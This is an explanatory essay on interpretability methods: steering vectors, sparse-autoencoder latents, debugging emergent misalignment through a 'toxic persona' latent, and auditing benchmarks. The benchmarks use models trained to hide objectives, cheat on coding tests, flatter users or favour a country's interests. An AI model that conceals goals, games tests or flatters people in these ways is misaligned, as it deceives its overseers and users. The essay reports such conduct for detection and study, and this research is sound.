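A steering vector can contain more than its label mentions. Suppose that medical texts add a direction m to the activation, that formal texts add another direction r, and that everything else averages out. If 90% of the medical examples are formal but only 20% of the others are, the difference of means is

v = m + (0.9 − 0.2)r = m + 0.7r

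Steering with v then makes the model bring up illness and write more formally. An experimenter who scores only the topic will call v a medicine vector. Choosing equally formal examples for both groups removes the r term, but this method works only for properties that someone has thought of.

Anthropic raises the same possibility for its own vectors, which might combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically. Steering against such a vector would make the model behave worse even if recognising tests had no effect on its behaviour. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the latents don't seem to be about ethics.

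Different vectors can also have the same effect. In the earlier example with two-number activations, everything later in the network depended only on the second number. Adding (0, 1) or (5, 1) would therefore change the output in exactly the same way, although the two vectors point in very different directions. More generally, suppose the later layers respond to a small change in h roughly as a matrix J would. If u is a direction they ignore, so that Ju = 0, then

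J(v + u) = Jv

and v + u steers as well as v does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. Adding perpendicular components to a vector, extracting it by another method and testing on varied prompts all failed to separate vectors with equivalent effects. The paper doesn't confirm that the directions it treats as ignored are exactly those with Ju = 0. Still, it makes a strong case that behaviour alone can't show that one particular vector represents a concept. Researchers could make a more modest claim about whatever part of these vectors the later layers respond to, which in the two-number example is the 1 in second place.

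Finally, steering can put the model into a state that it never reaches otherwise. The direction described by Makelov and colleagues did this by activating a normally inactive path. Very strong steering may have a similar effect. Arad and colleagues raised one latent by ten times the largest activity of any latent on the prompt to compute the output score. The model's response is useful for choosing latents to steer with, but it may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary text. Researchers studying the mechanism should use changes no larger than those found in real texts, and check whether natural variation in the latent is associated with the same behaviour.

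*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to state the limits of such results. If changing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse requests, researchers may claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will still work against a new jailbreak.

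### When steering carries over to new settings

Even engineers with no interest in mechanisms need to know whether an intervention still works in a new setting. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a steering vector's effect varies with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer, and can weaken when the texts change in reasonable ways. The paper's hypothesis is that a vector will be more reliable if the two groups of activations used to make it are well separated.

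*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies a measure that researchers can compute before they steer. The vectors it studies come from pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour and one not. If δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, then v is the average of the δᵢ, and

agreement = average of cos(δᵢ, v)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Steering tended to succeed where agreement was high, and was less reliable where the two groups of activations overlapped along v. The differences were fairly similar in size, so the paper attributes unreliable steering mainly to pairs that point in different directions. Low agreement suggests that no single direction captures the behaviour. High agreement is reassuring for texts like those in the pairs, but the hospital's engineers would have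 to measure it again for patients' messages.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also varied between sets of scenarios. In Anthropic's 50 scenarios testing whether the model would sabotage research, steering produced one or a few misaligned actions. It produced none in scenarios about financial crime. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses Anthropic's similar steering of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, which made the model remark on tests less often but hardly changed its rate of misaligned behaviour. Hua tentatively suggests that different training had made the model rely less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well. A commenter questioned whether fewer remarks meant that the model recognised tests less often, since steering might also make it less willing to say controversial things. On either account, steering that changed behaviour in one model did not dependably change the same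 behaviour in a later one.

Some latents may have no fixed effect to carry over, even if the model depends on them. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a latent had one steady effect, the changes would all lie along a single direction. This was rare in all three kinds of SAE they tested. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects along only a few directions. Latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy differs each time.

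Hoang and colleagues removed latents rather than adding them, so their results bear on steering only indirectly. They suggest that a correct label could fail the holiday test. If the medicine latent helps the model look up whatever illness the user has described, adding its direction to a chat about a holiday might have no recognisable effect, because there is no illness to look up. Ablating the latent on the post about the sick child would then be a better test of whether the model uses it.

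## Debugging models and discovering the unexpected

A filter or steering vector uses a feature directly, so errors in the feature affect the result. In debugging and discovery, a feature may only have to suggest an idea. An engineer sees which latents are unusually active when a model misbehaves, guesses at the cause, and tests the guess, possibly without using the latents at all. Errors in the feature matter less in this case because the later tests can catch them. But success is also weaker evidence about the feature, because the tests checked the engineer's guess rather than the feature.

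### From bad car advice to a "toxic persona"

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank. To measure misalignment, they gave each copy 44 prompts and had a language model grade the answers for malice or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

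They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that made it most malicious without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Subtracting these latents' directions made the fine-tuned copies less malicious.

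The researchers interpreted the ten latents only after this. The strongest, latent #10, was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. They called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. These findings suggested an explanation for the symptom. During its original training, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character, including some who would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes those characters more active, so the model also shows their other habits.

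Wang and colleagues repaired the copy trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it further, this time briefly on correct code, and then repeated the 44-prompt test. After 35 small training steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. In a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some did not return fully to their original level.

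This repair did not use the latent, and someone who had never trained an SAE could have tried it. The SAE contributed the explanation and possibly an early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, latent #10 was already more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose only once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Latent #10 also separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had used many of the same misaligned models to choose it. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks provided a better test. It scored zero on the 44 prompts, yet latent #10 was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy, since they already knew about the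 misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and could compare the model with itself before brief fine-tuning.

### Was the persona the cause?

Steering in both directions is good evidence that latent #10 can control the misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning produced the misbehaviour through a persona. Steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. Some other evidence doesn't depend on the SAE. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a persona, described there as a "bad boy persona".

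Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to near normal. They then searched a million web documents for likely origins of these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the persona explanation, but such stories would also contain cruelty, threats and strong language, and the latents might track any of these instead.

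Another worry is that a latent chosen by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning may only describe the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a group of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It then compares interventions on these directions with interventions on equally large groups of random directions. This is a better design for a causal claim, because the later misbehaviour can't have influenced the choice of directions.

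The persona explanation now has more support than latent #10 does. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour. They therefore ranked latents by an estimate of their effect on a particular answer. If a is the activation at one token, ā is the average activation over many prompts and d is the latent's direction, the estimate is

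δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where g is the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss on that answer changes as a changes. As with a probe, the loss is −log p, though p is now the answer's probability. Suppose g · d is −0.2, so that more of d makes the answer likelier, and a contains 3 units more of d than average. Then δ is 0.6. Reducing d to its average amount should raise the loss by about 0.6, which would cut the answer's probability by almost half. A latent needs both parts to score highly: it has to be active on the prompt, and its activity has to favour the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δ over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, which removes much of what the two answers have in common.

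The estimate assumes that g stays roughly constant as the amount of d changes, so the researchers still checked the top 100 latents by steering. This set contained more latents that could control the misbehaviour than the set of 100 whose activity had changed most. They applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and to another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both cases, and it was also the most effective for steering towards either fault. It responded to heated political writing, and they called it "provocative".

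That finding complicates the original diagnosis, because a provocative style and a toxic character are different explanations, and each would mean looking for different things in the training data. They may be separate causes, or the two latents may divide up much the same part of the activations in different ways, as the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied seem to do.

### Repairs that use a feature

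SHIFT, which Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), is an earlier method that does repair a model through its features. They used it on a classifier that wrongly relied on gender. According to *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, they found the latents related to gender and fixed each one at its average activity, which corrected how the classifier generalised. The labels matter because they determine which latents a person removes. If the hospital's engineers had a sparse probe with twenty latents, they could similarly remove one labelled "formal register" and test the probe again on chatty clinical questions. An improvement would show that the removal helped and would be some evidence for the label, though removing a latent for long sentences might produce the same result.

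A repair can also work before anyone has a good explanation. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of the actions it chose were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list.

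A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. If those rates held for all the actions in the dataset, the share of bad actions would fall from about 33% to just under 10%. Steering worked much better here than the failed corrections in *Detection Without Correction*, and an engineer could reasonably want to use it.

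But a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the steering effect, so the direction may represent something about the list's format as well as whatever leads the model to invent an action. Ready-made SAEs provided no interpretable features for the errors, and adjusting particular components of the network fixed at most 8.9% of them. Aghzal and colleagues describe their explanation as partial, though their repair depended on the direction. OpenAI's researchers had a plausible explanation, but their repair didn't depend on it. In both cases, a successful retest supports the repair more than it supports any account of the feature.

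### The hidden-objective auditing game

Engineers can only debug a fault they have noticed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover one. They gave a model the secret objective of exploiting biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model.

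*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the model. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. They then trained it on examples of biased answers, and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and conceal its objective. They left a few biases out of this later training, so the model had encountered them only in the documents. In the replication, the model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

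Three of the four teams found the objective. Auditors could use the model's behaviour, its training data and SAE tools, so the teams' success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. The SAE in the original study also had an unusual advantage because its own training data included the synthetic documents. An auditor could learn about the biases by finding those documents in the model's training data, without using any latents.

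Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a repeatable version of the game with AI agents as the auditors. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one investigation, an agent guessed from the interpretability tool's output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. It warns that the results may not be typical, because it also used this game to develop the agents.

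Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried an SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. Among the 20 latents most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, they found one that was active where the model exploited a bias, such as by recommending a film or writing unnecessary decimal places. It was also active on the synthetic documents. In the original model, the latent responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers already knew the objective, but an auditor who looked up the latent's usual meaning might well have passed over it. They ran no auditing game themselves and say they don't know whether the latent would have helped a team.

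### Auditing benchmarks in 2026

One hidden objective is too small a sample for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or conversations showing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

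With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts for the target, and the top one raised success to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. They did help in one case, where a model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
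|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE latents and their labels | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words | 14 |
| Varied prompts with the opening words of the answer supplied | 15 |
| Varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 15 |

The latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about policy. This is a real discovery by the task's standard. But someone who compared the SAE only with ordinary chat would greatly overestimate its importance, since two of the other tools found the behaviour almost every time without using activations.

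Part of the problem was how the agent used the latents. One model cheated on programming tests and hid it, and its latents had labels about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw these labels but asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A better investigator might get more from the same latents. But the researchers had already filtered incoherent material out of the SAE's output, and many tools did worse than ordinary chat on the models that were hardest to audit.

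In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examine a problem with all such comparisons. An auditor with an internal tool may succeed because the model would have revealed the answer without it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it by a rule that used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten decisions and tried to predict others.

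Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. The best achievable accuracy with the tool exceeds the best without it by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information W provides about Y once the auditor has the rest. If D and V already settle the decision, I is zero, and so is the limit. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 units of information (in nats, which use natural logarithms). The limit applies to a perfect auditor. A real one could still benefit from a tool that presents the same information more clearly.

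When the models' explanations of their own behaviour were correct, prompting for those explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but SAEs gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the readings from most of the other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input and their values. For example, a latent could correctly indicate that a car was red even if the model's rule ignored colour.

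The SAEs came from the original model, before it learned any of these rules, so their dictionaries may have lacked the right latents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) questions whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Results also vary with what researchers plant. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which uses models with biases in clinical settings, three internal tools all helped an auditor find racial biases, but one of them, steering, made age biases harder to find. These benchmarks are good evidence that SAEs don't help with every audit, but weaker evidence about faults that arise during ordinary training.

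### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, think the distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. They agree that SAEs have often lost to simpler methods on detection and steering benchmarks, which test acting on known concepts. In discovery, the researcher has a question and needs the method to supply the concept that answers it. That concept may be as familiar as surprise, and is "unknown" only because the researcher doesn't know that it is the answer.

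Their main example is an earlier study led by Movva on which headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on lists of numbers representing the headlines, selected the latents that predicted how many people clicked, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. A probe could not have discovered these hypotheses, because someone has to choose the concept before training the probe.

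Peng, Movva and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent can be useful. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis that mentioning a protest affects clicks. Researchers can then test this without the latent's activations, by marking every headline that mentions a protest and counting the clicks.

The paper reports two alternative views. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, such as making a model less sycophantic, so success at discovering unknown concepts is no reason to put more work into SAEs. Others think the distinction between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, because SAEs may yet prove useful for known concepts too. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply to the first group that many fields have important questions about unknown concepts. They largely agree with the second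 group, and cite the improved steering results of Arad and colleagues as a reason not to rule out SAEs for known concepts.

The auditing benchmarks raise a harder problem for their position. A hidden behaviour is an unknown concept, and the paper lists finding undesirable behaviour in language models among the promising uses of SAEs. Yet SAEs provided little benefit in AuditBench and no reliable benefit in Pando. One difference is that the headline researchers had click data for every headline, which they used to choose which latents to examine. Wang and colleagues similarly had a misalignment score. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has no such measure, and must pick out the important latents from thousands of irrelevant ones. The evidence so far fits the narrower claim that SAEs are good at suggesting unknown explanations for effects that someone can already measure.

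One experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this limit may not be absolute. They ranked latents again without the 44 prompts, using only the change in activity on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone could read those 100 labels and become suspicious, but would still need a way to test which latents mattered.

### Does a confirmed discovery support the feature?

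In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard names to the difference between how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) and the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because of experiments.

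Suppose the hospital's engineers want to know why staff rate some of the chatbot's answers as unhelpful. A latent labelled "doses for children" is more active on the messages that led to those answers. Nurses then read a sample of messages without seeing the latent's activity, and mark the ones that ask about children's doses. Staff had rated 40% of the answers to those questions as unhelpful, compared with 10% of the others. This is good evidence about where the chatbot does badly, and its strength doesn't depend on how the engineers got the idea to check questions about children's doses.

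Whether they have also learned something about the latent depends on what they compare. For a claim F about the latent and the nurses' result E, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of F after E = odds of F before E × P(E given F) / P(E given not F)

Suppose the latent responds either to children's doses or to "mg/kg", a unit that staff often use for them. The labeller could easily have written "doses for children" in either case, and the nurses would then have got the same result. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the discovery hardly favours either reading. If the alternative is instead that the latent activates at random, the ratio is higher, because a random latent would have been less likely to lead anyone to the right messages. The confirmed discovery therefore slightly supports the claim that the latent is associated with children's doses.

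The engineers can get much better evidence by reusing the nurses' marks. They can check whether the latent is active on questions about children's doses that never mention "mg/kg", and inactive on questions about adults that do.

Repeated success is more informative than a single success. If Kekulé had dreamed the correct structures of fifty molecules, chemists would have had good reason to investigate his dreams. The headline study has something like this record, since its SAE led to more confirmed hypotheses than the other methods did. This is evidence that the whole procedure is useful, including the selection and labelling of latents. It is much weaker evidence about any single latent, and the people who clicked on the headlines were not using the model's activations.

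The connection is closer when the hypothesis is about the model itself. Peng, Movva and colleagues' other main example is a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the researchers found a feature for "rabbit" active before the model had begun the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes in advance. Marking texts for mentions of rabbits could not test that idea, so the researchers still needed the activations, which they changed to confirm it. A successful intervention of this kind supports the hypothesis and the feature together, subject to the usual doubts about steering.

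The persona explanation falls between the headline and rabbit examples. It is a claim about the model, but some of the evidence for it, such as o3-mini's written reasoning, isn't directly connected to latent #10. That evidence makes it more likely that a persona contributes to the misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the model represents the persona with this latent. A more direct test would hold latent #10 at its original level in a misaligned copy of the model, change nothing else, and measure how much misbehaviour remains. If most of it remained, the latent would have helped researchers find a good explanation despite playing only a small part in the mechanism.

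## Whether success on a task is evidence of truth

People have used features to sort messages, change a model's answers and find the causes of faults. These successes seem to be evidence that the model computes with the features. Scientific realists draw the same kind of inference about electrons and genes, and philosophers have argued over it since the 1970s. Much of their dispute is about how likely a false claim is to succeed. Researchers can study that question more directly for features than historians can for scientific theories.

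### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Physicists' success in predicting experiments and building working devices is unsurprising if electrons exist and behave roughly as physicists describe them, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if there are no electrons.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out the realist argument from success to truth in order to attack it. Realists argue that a theory will typically succeed if it is approximately true, or if its central terms refer to things that exist. Because scientific theories do succeed, realists conclude that the theories are probably approximately true and that their terms probably refer. Laudan noticed that realists rarely defined success. He took them to mean something practical, such as making correct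 predictions, intervening effectively and passing standard tests.

A pragmatist judges features by much the same achievements. The matching argument for the medicine latent is that the hospital's filter would sort messages well if the model used the latent to represent medicine. The filter does sort them well, so the model probably uses the latent that way. The conclusion isn't certain, because the filter might work for some other reason. The argument is stronger when other reasons are less likely.

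### Successful theories that were false

Laudan checked the link between success and truth against the history of science and found exceptions in both directions. His list of successful theories that described things that don't exist includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, the heat fluid caloric, and the ethers of nineteenth-century physics. Some were very successful. Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an ether, and Siméon Poisson deduced from Fresnel's theory that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago found the spot by experiment.

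Conversely, some theories were unsuccessful for a long time even though they described things that exist. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms because they made more progress with a chemistry based on affinities between substances. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years, until geologists accepted a heavily modified version.

The pessimistic induction is the argument that today's successful theories will probably be abandoned, as the theory of the ether was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces it to a controversy in Paris in the 1890s, when the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt. The physiologist Charles Richet replied that science had never promised to reveal the essence of things, but had produced the railways and the electric battery. Richet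 gave up the stronger claim and defended science by its usefulness, much as some interpretability researchers now defend SAEs.

Henri Poincaré pointed out that Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappear in Maxwell's theory, although physicists interpreted them quite differently by then. He concluded that successful theories capture real relations between things whose nature stays hidden. Ludwig Boltzmann thought that entities such as atoms could also survive a change of theory. He warned people who trusted only the equations that a history of discarded ideas would count against the equations too, unless the equations had lasted better.

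Many realists today believe only in the parts of a theory that produced its success. They credit the success of Fresnel's theory of light to his equations and not to the ether. Kyle Stanford objected in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that people can identify the unnecessary parts only in hindsight, since Maxwell himself considered the ether indispensable. Engineers are better placed than Maxwell was, because they can apply Chang's necessity test to a label straight away. By that test, the label "medicine" has so far not proved necessary to the success of the hospital's filter.

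*Successful science without miracles* offers another reply: a new theory, even if also false, is typically closer to the truth than the one it replaces. This may well hold for labels that researchers revise after testing, but it gives little support to a label that no one has revised because no one has tested it outside a single task.

Pragmatists are less vulnerable to the pessimistic induction. Peirce identified truth with the opinion that inquiry would finally settle on, so he could treat the ether as an opinion that didn't last. Chang, who ties truth to coherent activities, can say that the ether was true to a degree. Claims about usefulness have also survived better than claims about hidden mechanisms. People still use Fresnel's equations to calculate reflections, for example. History therefore supports treating the two kinds of claim differently. It also suggests caution about features,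 because the ether had passed much harder tests than any latent has.

### The inference in odds

Bayes' theorem can weigh the filter's success in the same way as the discovery about children's doses:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(success | claim true) / P(success | claim false)

Suppose the engineers give the mechanism claim a probability of 0.2 before any test, which corresponds to odds, p/(1 − p), of 0.25. If the claim is true, the filter has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, rather than 1, because someone might set the threshold badly. If the claim is false, suppose the chance is 0.4. Success then doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of about 0.33. If the filter instead had a 0.02 chance of succeeding when the claim is false, success would multiply the odds by 40, raising them to 10, a probability of about 0.91.

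Putnam's word "miracle" implies that the false-success rate for scientific theories is close to zero, and Laudan's list is evidence that it isn't. For a latent, the rate depends on which other explanations could account for the success. The invented numbers in this table show how the two rates could arise. The second column gives the probability of each rival explanation if the mechanism claim is false. The last column is for a test in which ablating the latent on chatty posts about illness makes the medical advice worse and leaves other answers unchanged.

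| Rival explanation | Share | Chance that the filter succeeds | Chance that the ablation test succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent responds to formal register | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| It responds to medicine, but the model doesn't use it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| It responds to nothing relevant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Weighted average | | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The filter's success eliminates only the third rival. A second year of success with similar messages would then leave the probability at 0.33, however many messages the filter sorted, because the mechanism claim and the two remaining rivals all predict that success equally well. Passing the ablation test is much stronger evidence because the feature would probably fail it if any of the rivals were true. Null features, which carry no meaning, can help measure false-success rates, but they mostly represent the third rival.

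The prior probability that a theory is true also matters, and Colin Howson objected in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that the no-miracles argument ignores it. If true theories are rare enough, most successful theories will be false even though few false ones succeed. For example, if 1% of theories are true, and 80% of true theories and 2% of false ones succeed, a successful theory has only about a 29% chance of being true. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that no one can estimate what share of all theories is true, and that philosophers should argue about particular theories instead. The same advice seems right for features. A latent picked from a large dictionary after a quick look at its label deserves a much lower prior than one whose label has held up when tested against hard negatives.

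In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen explained the success of science by comparing theories to species. Unsuccessful theories die out, so it is no miracle that the surviving ones are successful. Researchers select features in a similar way. If they test 50 unrelated latents that each have a 2% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Someone who hears only about the latent that passed should therefore use the false-success rate for the whole search. Retesting that latent on data that wasn't used to choose it brings the rate back down.

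### Rivals that no one has thought of

The table contains only rivals that someone has thought of. Stanford's main argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* is that scientists have repeatedly overlooked alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass on its characteristics. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the possibility that parents and children resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. If scientists have usually missed such alternatives, they are probably missing some now. Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, discusses a related objection, the argument from the bad lot, which says that the best available explanation may be false if everyone has overlooked the true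 one.

Suppose the medicine latent responds to someone being in need of help. Ablating it on the post about the sick child would then make the advice worse, as the mechanism claim predicts. If overlooked alternatives like this one make up a tenth of the probability that the claim is false, and each has a 0.8 chance of passing the ablation test, the chance that a false claim passes rises from 0.02 to about 0.1, and the posterior probability of the claim falls from 0.91 to about 0.67.

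This correction is large, and no one can know how large it should be. But a researcher who thinks of the rival label can test it quickly, as Darwin could not, by ablating the latent on a post about a child who is lost but perfectly well. Researchers can also ask several people and language models to suggest rival labels before they look at any results. This won't find every rival because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a model may contain structure that people have no word for.

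### Winning or losing against a baseline

So far "success" has meant doing well at a task. Many tests of SAEs instead measured whether the latents did better than a baseline. That comparison settles which method someone should use, but it can be nearly irrelevant to the claim about mechanism.

On AxBench, a latent's loss to prompting at steering is weak evidence against the claim that the model uses the latent as labelled. Developers train language models to follow prompts, so the latent would probably lose even if the claim were true. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and the latent has a 95% chance of losing if the claim is true and a 99% chance if it is false. A loss then lowers the probability of the claim to just over 0.19. Eighteenth-century chemists similarly preferred affinities to atoms because affinities worked better at the time, even though atoms exist.

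Comparisons can also be unfair for reasons unrelated to the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for steering a model's output language, in which a difference of means on the raw activations scored 84.5 and one on SAE latents scored 42.3. The first method was applied at layer 20 and the second at layer 25, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone. They also point out that developers may want to use the same information in opposite ways. Strengthening language identity helps a model write in the chosen language, while removing it helps a search engine match texts across languages. Whether the model represents language identity doesn't depend on which of these a developer wants.

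Beating a baseline is weak evidence that a latent's label is correct if the baseline is weak. The medicine latent could beat a keyword list by responding to formal language, because keyword lists miss clinical questions that use unusual terms. The engineers would learn more from a baseline that tests this rival explanation, such as a classifier trained to score formality. They could compare it with the latent on chatty clinical questions and formal letters about parking. If the latent clearly did better, they could largely dismiss formality as the explanation. They would still need an intervention to find out whether the model uses the latent.

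### Pearl's ladder and what researchers claim

Joshi and colleagues think that much of the trouble comes from measuring one thing and reporting another. They recommend stating an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it. For the hospital's filter, it is the share of staff messages sorted correctly. For the mechanism claim, it has to involve some change in the model's computation. They then place each question on one of the three rungs of Pearl's ladder:

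| Rung | A question about the medicine latent | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the latent more active on medical texts? | Its recorded activity on labelled texts |
| Intervention | Does ablating it make medical answers worse on average? | Ablation on many prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would this answer about the sick child have been worse without it? | A change to the same run, with an account of what stays fixed |

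Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher rung. For instance, a probe's accuracy is associational evidence. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found that how easily a probe can extract a property does not correlate with how much the model depends on it.

The gap between the second and third rungs is narrower in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues accept that such a result can support a claim about that run, but argue that ordinary interventions usually lack a model of what should stay fixed. Their objection is stronger for questions about meaning. For example, "If the model had not recognised this as medical" does not specify which activations to change,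 or whether the model should still recognise that the writer is a worried parent.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They rated each claim's method and language separately as associational, interventional or counterfactual, from the lowest rung to the highest. For language, "predicts" counted as associational, "causally affects" as interventional, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language from a higher rung than their method. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two rungs for 12.4%. A two-rung gap occurs, for example, when someone trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" the property.

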